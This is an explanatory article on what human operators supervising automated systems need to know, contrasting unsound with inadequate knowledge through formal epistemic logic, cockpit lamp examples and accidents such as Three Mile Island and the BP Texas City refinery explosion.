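# Unsound and Inadequate Knowledge in the Human Supervision of Automated Systems

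## What does a person supervising an automated system need to know?

In supervisory control, a person instructs, monitors and corrects a system that otherwise runs itself. Examples include a pilot using autopilot, the controller of a chemical plant, a driver using cruise control, a nurse in charge of an infusion pump, and someone who gives a task to an AI agent and checks on it occasionally. Engineers call all of these people operators. The machine does most of the work, but operators still have to set its goals and notice when something goes wrong so they can step in.

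An operator watching a display may fail to notice a problem because they have come to believe something false about the system, or because they never received the information that would reveal the problem. In both cases, an observer sees the machine go wrong and the operator do nothing. But what is happening in the operator's mind is quite different, and this affects what the operator is likely to do next and what an engineer would have to change.

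### The supervisor's tasks

The idea of supervisory control came out of space flight. According to *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army primer on air defence, the engineer Thomas Sheridan was interested in the delay between a long-range spacecraft and its controllers on the ground. A signal can take several minutes to several hours, so nobody can steer the craft in real time. Sheridan suggested dividing control between the people on the ground and the computers on board.

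The term "supervisory control" comes from the supervision of office staff. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, compares the operator to a manager whose staff turn general directions into detailed actions and then summarize the results. In one very simple example, an elevator operator sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button, which counts as supervisory control because it overrides an automatic mode. In a nuclear power plant, the main safeguards trigger electronically when conditions become extreme, while the people in the control room take the follow-up actions and manage milder failures themselves.

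Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. Sheridan's list in *Automation* adds diagnosing problems as a separate task. In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) reduce Sheridan's account to commanding the system according to its specification, monitoring it to ensure that it performs as required, and identifying and correcting anomalies. They point out that each of these tasks requires knowledge of what the system is currently doing and of the rules it should follow.

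One of the paper's passing examples is a tank whose cover must stay shut until the pressure inside has dropped below a set limit. To command the cover to open, the operator has to know both the current pressure and the limit. Monitoring also requires both, because the operator can interpret a reading of, say, 3 bar only by comparing it with the limit. To correct a fault, the operator needs both and some idea of how the tank will respond to each action.

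None of this requires the operator to know everything. Sheridan and Hennessy assumed that a supervisor cannot be aware of all the events in a complex system at once, and might not be able to digest them anyway. They wanted the system to provide all the information appropriate to a particular decision, "but no more", and to alert the operator to conditions that may need attention. Moses and Shamo set a similar minimum, in which an operator may be ignorant of most of what a system could do, provided that she can always tell when what it is doing now is bad.

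### The interface and the mental model

A driver has just passed a sign that limits her speed to 25 miles per hour, and her speedometer reads 40. Moses and Shamo use this driver to separate two sources of knowledge. One is the interface, meaning everything that gives the operator information about the system at that moment. It consists of indicators: lamps, gauges, messages and alarms, and also their silence, since people draw conclusions from an alarm that does not sound. (The road sign is not part of the car, but it works here as one more display.)

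Neither number alone tells the driver that she is in danger of getting a ticket. She has to see that 40 is more than 25, which Moses and Shamo treat as automatic for any competent adult, and apply a rule she already knows, that driving faster than the limit may lead to a ticket. Her stock of such rules is her mental model, which is the other source. She would have driven on without worry if the speedometer had stuck at 20 or if she had never heard of speeding tickets, so an error can come from either source. Moses and Shamo leave out errors caused by displays that are hard to read or easy to overlook; they assume that the operator sees what is there and understands it.

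An elevator operator could see the passenger, but most operators have much less to go on. The National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man Machine?* (2018) reports Cummings's distinction between manual control, in which a person deals with the task directly, and supervisory control, in which a computer stands somewhere between the person and the task. Hawley and colleagues stress that the operator's commands go out through the machine and the operator's information comes back through it. In both Gulf wars, the Patriot missile batteries they study successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while crews monitored. The batteries also engaged friendly forces an unacceptable number of times, according to the primer, which attributes this to misclassified tracks (a track is the system's record of one flying object). A crew at a console can see the classification but usually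 can't see the aircraft to check it.

How much the operator is told also depends on the level of automation. Sheridan's ten-level scale, reproduced by Hawley and colleagues, runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the operator. At level seven, the computer carries out an action and must then inform the operator. At level eight, it informs the operator only if asked. At level nine, it decides whether to inform the operator.

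Operators usually learn their mental models in training, so the models normally start from fact. Moses and Shamo note that repeated experience with a system adds further beliefs, some of them unproven and perhaps wrong. Mental models are also incomplete, because a system of any ordinary size can behave in more ways than a person could learn. Sheridan and Hennessy extend the point to designers, whose understanding of their own system may miss consequences that appear only in operation.

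They also saw no easy way to find out what an operator's mental model contains. Operators often cannot describe their model, and their descriptions may contradict what they do. One method they suggested is to ask operators to predict what will happen if they take a particular action, and how likely that outcome is. An operator whose confident predictions often fail is overconfident and needs better training or better information. The method is useful because it distinguishes being wrong from being unsure, which a simple count of mistakes would not do.

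### A dark lamp and a missing one

Moses and Shamo require an operator's knowledge to be sound and adequate. It is sound if the things she thinks she knows, and the conclusions she draws from them, are true. It is adequate if she can recognise every unacceptable state, meaning any state outside the system's specification that she is supposed to notice.

Unsound knowledge is a false belief that the operator holds as something known because an indicator or a rule in the mental model is wrong. An operator has inadequate knowledge when she lacks information she needs to recognise some unacceptable state. The exact definitions take some logic, but these plain ones are enough for Moses and Shamo's best example, a lamp on a dashboard.

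A car's brake fluid lamp lights up when the fluid falls to a critical level. As long as the lamp works and stays dark, the driver knows that the level is not critical. She does not know whether the fluid is leaking, because a slow leak does not light the lamp until the level has dropped far enough. If the lamp fails and stays dark whatever happens, the fluid can drain away while she remains sure that she has plenty. She is right that the lamp is dark, but her knowledge is unsound because a dark lamp no longer means that there is enough fluid, and nothing on the dashboard has changed to make her doubt that it does.

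A car with no such lamp is a different case. In the United States it would have to be old or imaginary, because a federal standard requires a warning light for loss of pressure or low fluid in the braking system, as NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, confirmed in reply to a public inquiry. The driver of this car knows that it gives no indication of the fluid level. The fluid drains away here too, and she cannot tell from her seat. Her knowledge is inadequate, but she believes nothing false. If asked whether there was enough brake fluid, she would say that she did not know, or that there was enough when she last looked.

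The driver with the broken lamp has the same gap in her knowledge, but she also believes a wrong answer.

### Where the distinction comes from

Moses and Shamo introduced the combination of soundness and adequacy as a test of what an operator knows. The underlying logic comes from earlier work on computer networks, not human operators. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990; first presented in 1984) is about networks in which each processor can act only on its own local information. Engineers who design such networks had long talked informally about what a processor "knows". For example, they would say that once the sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows that the packet has arrived and can safely discard its copy.

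Halpern and Moses set out to make talk of knowledge precise, beginning with two requirements. First, what an agent knows may depend only on the information it started with and the events it has observed since. Second, whatever an agent knows must be true. Philosophers customarily use this second requirement, called the knowledge axiom, to distinguish knowledge from belief.

The axiom suits processors better than people. If only true things count as known, the driver with the broken lamp simply fails to know the state of her brakes, and that description does not distinguish her from the driver who has no lamp. Moses and Shamo wanted to describe interfaces that mislead people, so they kept the strict notion and added a more modest one, which counts as known whatever the operator concludes from the indicators by a limited set of rules, whether or not it is true. With both notions, an engineer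 can check whether what a design's operators will conclude is true.

Other professions had been making similar distinctions without using the logic. Aviation engineers treat a misleading display and the loss of a display as different failures. Psychologists speak of situation awareness, which covers perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. A person can fall short at any of these by having a wrong picture or an incomplete one. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) prescribed a better display where the operator has too little time to get critical information, and perhaps special training where some of the system's signals are likely to mislead. Usage elsewhere is looser. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on occupational health and safety, warns that operators' mental picture of a computerised system "may be inadequate" for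 the response they have to make. It uses "inadequate" in the everyday sense, which covers false pictures as well as incomplete ones.

### Why the difference matters

The driver who knows that nothing reports her fluid level can open the bonnet and look, while the driver who doesn't know her lamp is broken sees no reason to, though she could look just as easily. The same is true at level eight of Sheridan's scale, where the operator learns what the computer did only by asking. An operator who is sure that it did nothing unusual will not ask. The book chapter *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* states that the operator must first estimate the state of the system and only then decide whether it needs human help. If the estimate is wrong, the operator may never consider whether to help.

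Sheridan and Hennessy make the same point about trust. They think operators' behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, whatever its real merits. Operators who distrust it, even mistakenly, may spend a good deal of extra time checking its low-level functions. Operators who trust it because it has always done well may intervene too seldom. This was the judgement of nine experts who met for two days, and their report gives no experimental evidence for it. But it fits the example of the two drivers, since whether a person checks depends on what she believes about the brakes, and the actual fluid level doesn't influence her until she looks.

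A gap in an operator's knowledge can do harm even when the operator knows about it. Checking takes time, and Sheridan and Hennessy expect that beyond some point an operator will prefer to do the whole task by hand. People under pressure also take shortcuts. The practitioners' site Human Factors 101 describes how they seek out data to fill the gaps in what they know, and how they may fall back on assumptions and past experience when they cannot find the data or have no time to search. Sometimes the data cannot be obtained at all. A ground controller may know that no sensor reports the position of a valve on a distant spacecraft, but has no way to inspect the valve.

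## How are the two failures defined, and can one occur without the other?

The driver with the broken brake lamp had both failures at once. Under Moses and Shamo's formal definitions, unsound knowledge is always inadequate too, but only because they make soundness part of what "adequate" means. If the two requirements are defined separately, an operator can fail either one while meeting the other, as the example of a single landing-gear lamp shows.

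### What the operator can tell apart

The model has three agents: the human operator, the automated system, and the environment, which covers everything else that matters, such as whether a policeman is watching a speeding driver. At any moment each agent is in a local state, and the three local states together form the global state. The operator's local state is all the information she has when she chooses her next action. A run is one possible history, which gives the global state at every moment. The model contains every possible run.

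Two states are indistinguishable to the operator if her local state is the same in both. For example, a slow leak and no leak are indistinguishable to her while the brake lamp is dark. Under the possible-worlds definition, the operator knows a fact p, written K(p), if p is true in every state indistinguishable from the present one.

What the supervisor knows depends heavily on which runs the model includes. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, illustrates this with a bed lamp and its switch. In the OFF position, the switch "knows" that the lamp is not lit. If no run contains a burnt-out bulb or a faulty cord, the switch in the ON position "knows" that the lamp is lit; otherwise it does not. Under this definition, an outside observer can ascribe knowledge to anything with a local state, regardless of whether it can think or how hard it would be to work out what that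 state implies.

This makes it a poor description of people. It implies that an operator who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them, which logicians call logical omniscience. Moses and Shamo cite Konolige's remark that a chess player with unlimited powers of reasoning would know the game's result after the first move. It also implies that the operator is never wrong, because she knows only what is true in all the states that look like the present one, and the present state is one of them.

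The definition also implies that an agent who does not know a fact knows that she does not know it. Moses and Shamo do not discuss this consequence, but Halpern and Pucella list it among the standard axioms in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. Suppose the model includes broken lamps, so that a driver looking at a dark lamp cannot rule out an empty reservoir. She cannot rule it out in any other state that looks the same to her, so in all of those states she does not know that she has enough fluid. By the definition, she therefore knows that she does not know. But the driver with the broken lamp has no idea that she is missing anything.

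### Conclusions drawn by rule

The more modest notion, bounded knowledge, replaces "true in every indistinguishable state" with a short procedure that starts from the operator's local state. It has three tiers:

1. Explicit knowledge is the raw information from the interface.
2. Automatic knowledge adds whatever a competent person sees at once, as the speeding driver saw that 40 is more than 25.
3. Deduction adds the conclusions of a fixed list of rules, which stand for the operator's mental model. Each rule has the form "if these facts hold, conclude this", and the operator goes through the list once.

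Moses and Shamo give the example of a pilot on final approach whose indicators show that the flaps are not fully extended and the landing gear is up. She sees immediately that the aircraft is not configured for landing. She applies a rule from her training, that an aircraft on final approach needs full flaps and gear down and locked, and concludes that she must go around (climb away and prepare for another attempt).

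B(p) can stand for "the operator boundedly knows p" (Moses and Shamo write it as a K with a hat). B(p) holds when p is among the results of the three steps. None of those steps compares p with the world, so the results may be false and may even contradict each other.

The limit of one round can keep a pilot from reaching a conclusion that follows from the rules she knows. Suppose she has learned that a dark lamp means unlocked gear and, as a separate rule, that unlocked gear makes a landing unacceptable. One round takes her from the dark lamp to the unlocked gear and no further, unless one of the two steps has become automatic. Moses and Shamo think this is a reasonable description of someone who has to decide quickly, and they leave longer chains of reasoning to future work. They also assume that she draws all her conclusions the instant the display changes, which they admit is unrealistic.

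Halpern and Pucella compare four ways to avoid logical omniscience. The syntactic approach lists what an agent knows. The awareness approach limits her knowledge to facts that involve concepts she is aware of, and the algorithmic approach limits it to facts that her algorithm can confirm. The impossible-worlds approach lets her consider worlds in which the laws of logic fail. All four can represent any finite collection of known facts, as long as the model may leave the agent with no genuine possible world. If she must consider at least one genuine world possible, the awareness and impossible-worlds approaches no longer allow her to know two facts that contradict each other. The syntactic approach still does, which makes it convenient for describing an operator with muddled rules or conflicting instruments.

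### Soundness and the detection condition

Soundness requires everything in the operator's explicit and automatic knowledge to be true at every moment of every run. It also requires every rule in her mental model to be correct, meaning that whenever the rule's conditions hold, at any moment of any run, its conclusion holds too. If both requirements are met, the operator never boundedly knows anything false.

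The definition is slightly stricter than that result needs. A pilot might believe that landing gear is locked down whenever it is not up. This rule is wrong because gear takes time to travel. But if her aircraft has no gear lamp, nothing shows her "not up" and she never uses the rule. Her system is formally unsound, although she has no false belief about the gear's position. If the aircraft had an accurate lamp that showed "not up", she would wrongly conclude that the gear was locked down while it was still moving.

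Moses and Shamo define adequacy using a proposition that means "the current state is not acceptable", here shortened to "bad". Whenever the state is bad, the operator must conclude that it is (if bad, then B(bad)), which is the detection condition. The system must also be sound, so that when the operator concludes that the state is bad, she is right.

A designer would want both clauses, but the second makes the two failures harder to tell apart. It makes an operator's knowledge inadequate if she has a single false rule, even one about the cabin lights, and even if she recognises every unacceptable state. Unsound knowledge is then inadequate by definition. Separating the two failures requires the detection condition alone, under which knowledge is inadequate if there is some unacceptable state the operator would not recognise, whatever else she believes.

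### One lamp for three positions

Moses and Shamo imagine a cost-cutting designer who reasons that a plane's wheels are either up or down, so one "wheels up" lamp should be enough. They use the lamp only to illustrate inadequacy, but every rule that a pilot could apply to it is worth trying.

The landing gear can be up, in transit or locked down. The lamp is lit when the gear is up and dark otherwise, so its two readings are "up" and "not up". The aircraft is about to land, and landing is acceptable only if the gear is locked down. In this example, the lamp never fails.

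When the lamp is lit, the gear is up, and a pilot with the obvious rule will correctly say that the state is unacceptable. When the lamp is dark, the gear may be in transit or locked, and she cannot tell which. Her judgment then depends on what she infers from "not up". A trusting pilot infers that the gear is locked, an undecided pilot infers nothing, and an alarmed pilot infers that the state is unacceptable.

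| Inference from "not up" | If the gear is in transit | If the gear is locked down | Sound? | Meets the detection condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting: "locked" | Believes something false and misses the danger | Is right | No | No |
| Undecided: nothing | Misses the danger | Has no view | Yes | No |
| Alarmed: "unacceptable" | Recognises the danger | Believes something false | No | Yes |

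The trusting pilot has both failures, like the driver with the broken lamp. The undecided pilot has inadequate knowledge but no false beliefs. The alarmed pilot never misses gear that is still moving, but she is wrong every time the gear is locked, so her knowledge is unsound but not inadequate. Each failure can therefore occur without the other.

No other rule does better. The pilot's local state is the same whether the gear is in transit or locked, so she draws the same conclusions in both cases. If they include "unacceptable", she is wrong when the gear is locked, and if they don't, she misses the unacceptable state when the gear is in transit. Adding further conclusions doesn't help. With bounded knowledge, a pilot could even conclude both "locked" and "unacceptable", and she would then meet the detection condition but always hold one false belief.

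The pilot's knowledge can be made both sound and adequate by changing what counts as unacceptable. Before they define adequacy, Moses and Shamo set a stronger requirement, that the operator should conclude "bad" in any state not *guaranteed* to be within acceptable bounds. Suppose that preparing to land without assurance that the gear is locked is itself unacceptable. Then the alarmed pilot is right every time, and her knowledge is both sound and adequate. But this lamp can never give her that assurance, so she would have to go around on every approach and could never land, even though her knowledge met the definition.

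A lamp that lights when, and only when, the gear is down and locked solves the problem. The pilot infers that the gear is acceptable for landing if the lamp is lit, and that it is unacceptable if the lamp is dark. Both rules are correct, and she recognises every unacceptable state. The new lamp has only two readings, like the old one, but they separate the acceptable position from the other two. She still can't tell whether unacceptable gear is up or in transit. She might want to know that when deciding how to correct the problem, but she doesn't need it to decide against landing.

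Real aircraft need more than one lamp. In the United States, the federal regulation *§ 25.729 Retracting mechanism* (eCFR) requires an indicator that shows "without ambiguity" that the gear and its doors are secured in the extended or retracted position. The manufacturer must place any switches so that they cannot cause a false "down and locked" reading when the gear is not fully extended. If the crew attempt to land without the gear locked down, an aural warning must sound early enough for them to lock it or go around. The warning system must keep false alerts to a minimum.

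The FAA's *Transport Airplane Landing Gear Retracting Mechanism* (2011), non-binding guidance from the aviation regulator, comes close to stating soundness and detection as separate rules for lamps. A green light for each gear unit should be on *only when* that unit is secured in the correct landing position. An alert should be on *at all times, except when* the gear and doors are secured in the landing or retracted position. The first rule makes it safe to infer "locked" from a green light. It doesn't require the light to come on, so a pilot who reads an unlit light as "not locked" could still be wrong, though in the safer direction. The second rule ensures that gear in transit always produces an alert. The alert is off when the gear is safely retracted, which is fine in cruise, but a pilot who has forgotten to lower the gear has to be warned by the aural warning instead.

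### What training cannot supply

The failure of every rule for the "wheels up" lamp is an instance of a general result, Moses and Shamo's Theorem 1: in a sound system, whatever the operator boundedly knows she also knows in the possible-worlds sense (if B(p), then K(p)).

To prove this, suppose the system is sound and the operator boundedly knows p. Take any state that she cannot distinguish from the present one. Her local state is the same there, so the three steps give the same results, including p. If p came from the display or from an automatic conclusion, then by the first clause of soundness it is true in the other state as well. If p came from a rule, the rule's conditions were part of her explicit and automatic knowledge, so by the first clause they are true in the other state. By the second clause the rule is correct there, so p is true there too. Therefore p is true in every state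 she cannot distinguish from the present one, which is what K(p) means.

The result doesn't depend on the three tiers. Halpern and Pucella define a sound knowledge algorithm in much the same way, as one that returns "yes" only when the fact is true in every world the agent considers possible. If an operator's conclusions depend only on her local state and are never false, each conclusion must be true in every state that looks the same to her. This applies even to an operator who can reason through ten rounds.

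In a sound system, everything the operator boundedly knows is true (Corollary 1), and if she does not know p in the possible-worlds sense, she does not boundedly know it either (Corollary 2, the theorem's contrapositive). Let p be "bad". When the gear is in transit, the pilot with the "wheels up" lamp can't rule out that it is locked, so K(bad) is false. If her knowledge is sound, B(bad) is false too, and she fails the detection condition. Moses and Shamo call such a design "fundamentally flawed". They use the same argument against the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose screen could look the same whether or not the machine had processed the operator's corrections.

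This limits what training can do. An instructor can change the pilot's rules, and with enough practice can make some of them automatic, but the same states will still look alike to her. If an acceptable and an unacceptable state look the same, no set of rules can make her knowledge both sound and adequate. The instructor can only choose which failure she has, for instance by turning a trusting pilot into an undecided or an alarmed one.

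One important qualification is that the modeller chooses what goes into a local state. Moses allows it to include everything the agent has observed so far. Suppose the pilot remembers when she lowered the gear and knows that it always locks within twenty seconds. Once twenty seconds have passed, she can conclude from "not up" that the gear is locked, though she can conclude little from it before then. Moses gives a similar example of a computer network in which one machine must print the largest number held by any machine. If that machine has a clock and knows how long messages take to arrive, it can eventually conclude that no larger number is on its way, without receiving another message.

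Training a pilot to watch the clock can therefore help, but only because the clock gives her new information. The method also assumes that the gear never sticks halfway. If it can stick, a pilot who sees a dark lamp after twenty seconds, or even two minutes, cannot tell from it whether the gear is locked or stuck, and detecting stuck gear is one of the main reasons she needs the lamp.

The converse of Theorem 1 does not hold, because a pilot may have all the information she needs and still fail to draw the conclusion. With the better lamp, K(bad) is true whenever the lamp is dark on approach, but a pilot who has never learned what a dark lamp means will infer nothing from it. Her knowledge is as inadequate as that of the undecided pilot with the cheap lamp, but a few minutes of instruction would fix it. An engineer who finds that operators miss some unacceptable state should therefore check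 K(bad) first. If it is false, the operators need more information, usually from a better display. If it is true, they need a rule, or practice in using one.

### The lamp or the rule

According to Moses and Shamo, unsound knowledge arises when the explicit or automatic knowledge is wrong, a rule is wrong, or both. The trusting pilot's rule is wrong, since her lamp works perfectly.

Copa Airlines flight 201, which crashed in 1992 on its way from Panama City to Cali, is a case of a wrong indicator. Ahrenbach (2018), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, describes how faulty wiring made the captain's attitude indicator, which shows how far the aircraft is tilted, show a left bank. The captain responded by rolling right, to 80 degrees, and the aircraft went into a steep dive that killed everyone on board. The rule that a pilot should correct a left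 bank by rolling right is correct, but the captain applied it to a bank that didn't exist.

The brake lamp that stays dark because it has failed is harder to classify. If the model records the driver's explicit knowledge as "the lamp is dark", that knowledge is true, and the fault lies in her rule that a dark lamp means enough fluid. If the model records it as "the fluid is not critical", her explicit knowledge is false and the rule matters little. Moses and Shamo describe the brake lamp in the first way, but they treat "device is ready to treat" as part of the Therac-25 operator's explicit knowledge, which makes the display itself false.

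Under the formal test, the system is unsound whether the fault lies in the user's rule or in the indicator, but the difference matters to the person who has to fix it. A sensible practical test is to ask what the designer meant the indicator to show. If a "wheels up" lamp goes dark when the gear starts to move, as its designer intended, a pilot who takes the dark lamp to mean "locked" has a bad rule, though the design makes that rule tempting. If a brake lamp stays dark when the reservoir is empty, the lamp isn't working as intended. The driver was right to learn her rule, and retraining her would only teach her to ignore the lamp.

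The answer also depends on which runs the model includes, as it did for the bedside switch. An engineer can prove that the driver's knowledge is sound by leaving broken lamps out of the model. But if the model includes every conceivable fault, the driver can learn almost nothing from any lamp, because these definitions treat improbable faults the same as likely ones.

A belief may also be true even though the system behind it is unsound. Suppose the trusting pilot correctly believes that her gear is locked. She would have believed the same thing with the gear in transit, so in the possible-worlds sense she doesn't know that it is locked, and her rule still fails the second clause of soundness. Moses and Shamo's informal description applies soundness to a particular state, where what the operator thinks she knows must be true. Their formal definition covers every moment of every run. Her knowledge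 of the gear is therefore sound on this landing under the informal description, but it was never sound under the formal definition.

The formal version is the one to use for design. If the gear usually locks well before touchdown, the trusting pilot will be right on almost every landing, and each of those landings will seem to confirm her rule. A long record of correct beliefs is therefore weak evidence of soundness unless it includes times when the gear was not locked.

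### Acting without knowing

The definitions so far concern what an operator concludes, and Moses's knowledge of preconditions principle connects this to what she may do. If a fact is a necessary condition for an action, then *knowing* that fact is also a necessary condition. His example is a cash machine that must pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but the machine refuses her because it has lost contact with the bank. The bank's rule mentions only her balance, not what the machine knows. But if the machine paid customers whose balances it could not confirm, it could eventually pay someone without enough money.

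The proof resembles that of Theorem 1. If an agent acts without knowing that the condition holds, then the condition is false in some state that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. If the agent's local state fully determines whether it acts, the agent also acts in that other state, so the condition is not necessary for the action. Moses calls actions that depend on the local state in this way "conscious", and the term also covers the actions of a cash machine.

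The principle restricts a pilot in the same way as the cash machine. She may land only if the landing gear is locked, so she must know that it is locked. If the "wheels up" lamp is her only source of information, she never knows this, so to avoid ever breaking the rule she can never land, even when the gear is working perfectly.

The principle fits human operators only in part. A tired pilot may land one day and go around another day with the same information, in which case her action is not "conscious" in Moses's sense. Designers can use the principle to identify what an operator needs to act correctly every time, but it doesn't predict that people will hold back when they don't know. Moses says the designer must make the knowledge available to the agent, which for a pilot depends on the lamp, and also make sure the agent detects that it has the knowledge, which depends on the pilot's rules.

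To hold back at the right moment, an operator must also notice that she doesn't know. Bounded knowledge, as described so far, doesn't capture this. A pilot who understands that "not up" is ambiguous and a pilot who has never given it a thought may both infer nothing about the gear. Ahrenbach has a logic that can separate them. It drops the axiom that people always know what they don't know, and it defines two safety properties:

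- Unsafety Delivery: if an action's safety condition is false, the pilot knows that it is false.
- Safety Negative Introspection: if the safety condition is false, the pilot knows that he does not know it to be true.

Unsafety Delivery is a version of the detection condition that uses possible-worlds knowledge and concerns one action at a time. It implies the weaker property, but not the reverse. Ahrenbach's counterexample has two indistinguishable worlds, with the safety condition false in one and true in the other. Gear in transit and gear locked are such a pair, and a pilot who understands the cheap lamp has the weaker property but not Unsafety Delivery.

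The trusting pilot shows both failures. In Ahrenbach's logic, anyone who believes something also believes that she knows it. If she knew that she did not know it, she would hold contradictory beliefs, which the logic rules out. So a pilot who falsely believes that the gear is locked cannot recognise that she does not know it.

Ahrenbach applies this to Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice probably blocked a probe that measures airspeed, the airspeed indicators disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft switched to a control mode without some of its normal protections against a stall. The pilot then pulled the nose up hard. Ahrenbach infers that the pilot believed these protections were still in place, and therefore didn't know that he did not know their status.

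Ahrenbach infers the pilot's beliefs from his actions, using an axiom that a pilot acts only if he believes the action is safe. Ahrenbach calls the mistaken belief the only explanation for the pilot's inputs, which seems too strong, since a startled person may pull back on the controls without any belief about the control mode. There is little other work to compare this with, as Wang and Pinto (2023) found very few formal models of what operators know and believe in their *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*. They suggest that the available tools are inefficient and unintuitive for domain experts, and that logical omniscience makes the approach a poor match for people. One of the models they found covers a later moment in the same flight and reproduces the investigators' conclusion that just before the crash the pilots believed none of the signals on the display.

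Moses and Shamo's framework can express this kind of awareness too, because a rule's conclusion can be about knowledge. An instructor could teach the pilot with the "wheels up" lamp the rule "if the lamp shows 'not up', I do not know that the gear is locked". The rule is correct whether the gear is in transit or locked, so it keeps her knowledge sound. She still can't recognise gear in transit, but she has a reason to go around or to ask someone on the ground to look at the wheels.

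## How does a display give an operator false beliefs?

The driver with the broken brake lamp formed a false belief because a single component had failed. Most displays have more parts that can fail. A sensor responds to a physical quantity, electronics turn its signal into a value, and a panel or screen presents that value as a symbol. The operator then applies a rule to the symbol and forms a belief. In four accidents between 1979 and 2005, this process failed at different steps.

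### A lamp wired to the command

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The valve was on top of the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. The valve had opened correctly when the pressure rose, but it did not close when the pressure fell, and cooling water began to escape. The valve's lamp in the control room went dark, so the operators concluded that the valve had shut.

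The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the lamp showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The lamp's circuit did not sense the valve's position. Surfing Complexity's *Your lying virtual eyes* quotes a Wikipedia account in which the lamp was labelled "Light on – RC-RV2 open" and lit whenever the valve's solenoid had power. In that account, the plant had added the lamp after the valve stuck open during startup testing. If so, the lamp could not detect the fault that prompted its installation.

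The circuit worked as built, but the label referred to the valve and not to the solenoid, so the lamp was a false indicator, judged by what its designer meant it to show. The lamp was dark whether the valve was shut or stuck open, so even an operator who understood the wiring could not have used the lamp to tell which had happened.

Other instruments could have helped. BTW Media's *Three Mile Island control room instrumentation accountability* lists a drain pipe that was hotter than normal, rising radiation in the containment building, a sump filling with water, and falling coolant pressure. No display combined these to show the valve's state or how much water was left. The drain pipe's temperature indicator was behind a seven-foot instrument panel, and the operators had not been trained to use it.

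The operators also had reasons to discount an odd signal. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room, and inspectors found many instruments out of calibration. Someone who works with such instruments can easily blame a strange reading on a bad gauge, though it is hard to know how often the operators did so that morning.

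They closed a second valve downstream after about two hours and twenty-two minutes. Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* puts the loss in the first 100 minutes at some 32,000 gallons, more than a third of what the reactor's cooling system could hold. (Regulators later required plants to indicate the valve's actual position.)

### A reading that fell as the tower filled

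On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a distillation tower 170 feet tall. The sensor that measured its liquid level covered a span of only five feet near the bottom, so a reading of 100 per cent meant about nine feet of liquid. The CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), from the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, compares the readings with the heights that investigators calculated afterwards:

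| Time | Reading | Height the reading implied | Actual height |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the night shift filled the tower | 99% | 8.95 ft | 13.3 ft |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

At 1:14 p.m., liquid spilled over the top of the tower into the pipework. Relief valves opened and sent it to a drum with a stack open to the air. The vapour ignited six minutes later, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

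The day board operator, who ran the unit from a control room, watched the false reading fall and thought it was accurate. He reasonably expected the level to drop as the tower heated up, because it usually had in earlier startups.

The CSB thinks the likely cause was that nobody had calibrated the sensor for the density of this liquid at operating temperature. This would also explain why the reading fell steadily. Once liquid covered the whole span, the reading depended on the liquid's density and not its height, and the density was falling as the liquid heated up. A sensor that stayed at 100 per cent would at least have shown the operator that there were nine feet of liquid or more, though he would not have known the exact level. The miscalibrated sensor gave him a figure within the normal range, and he believed the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the span.

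The operator had evidence against the tower's level reading, which fell for three hours. At 10:10 a.m., feed was entering the tower at 20,000 barrels a day, and he knew he had shut the valve through which liquid left for storage. His screen wrongly showed 4,100 barrels a day still leaving. Even if that much had been leaving, about 28,000 gallons an hour would have been accumulating in the tower and its equipment, which is hard to reconcile with a falling level. To notice this, he had to compare the flow in with the flow out while also running two other units. The two flows were on different screens, the control system did not calculate the balance, and the startup procedure did not explain how to calculate it.

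The tower had a second high-level alarm, independent of the sensor, which should have sounded at 7.9 feet. It had failed during the night without anyone noticing, and the board operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. The operators did not know that this alarm was set to sound at a level equivalent to a reading of 78 per cent. If the board operator had known, he would have realized that the alarm should have been sounding when he resumed the startup and saw a reading of 97 per cent, and he would have had to doubt either the alarm or the reading. The first alarm had been on since 3:09 a.m., but operators regularly filled the tower past it and expected it to be on.

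The outside crew could have checked the level through a sight glass on the tower, but he knew that residue had made the glass unreadable for years, so he didn't ask them to. When the pressure rose at 12:41 p.m., the crew blamed overheating at the bottom of the tower, which had happened in earlier startups. The board operator became concerned that no liquid was leaving, and he began to open the valve a minute later. Hot liquid started to flow out at 12:59 and passed through a heat exchanger, where it warmed the incoming feed. The contents of the tower expanded, and the level at the top kept rising.

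Operators at the refinery had reported during the maintenance shutdown that the level sensor was unreliable, and supervisors had decided to repair it after the startup. But according to the CSB, the people who carried out the startup did not know that the reading was wrong. Past experience didn't help them either. In 15 of the last 19 startups, including this one, the liquid had risen beyond the sensor's range. None of the earlier ones had ended in an explosion, and managers had not investigated them.

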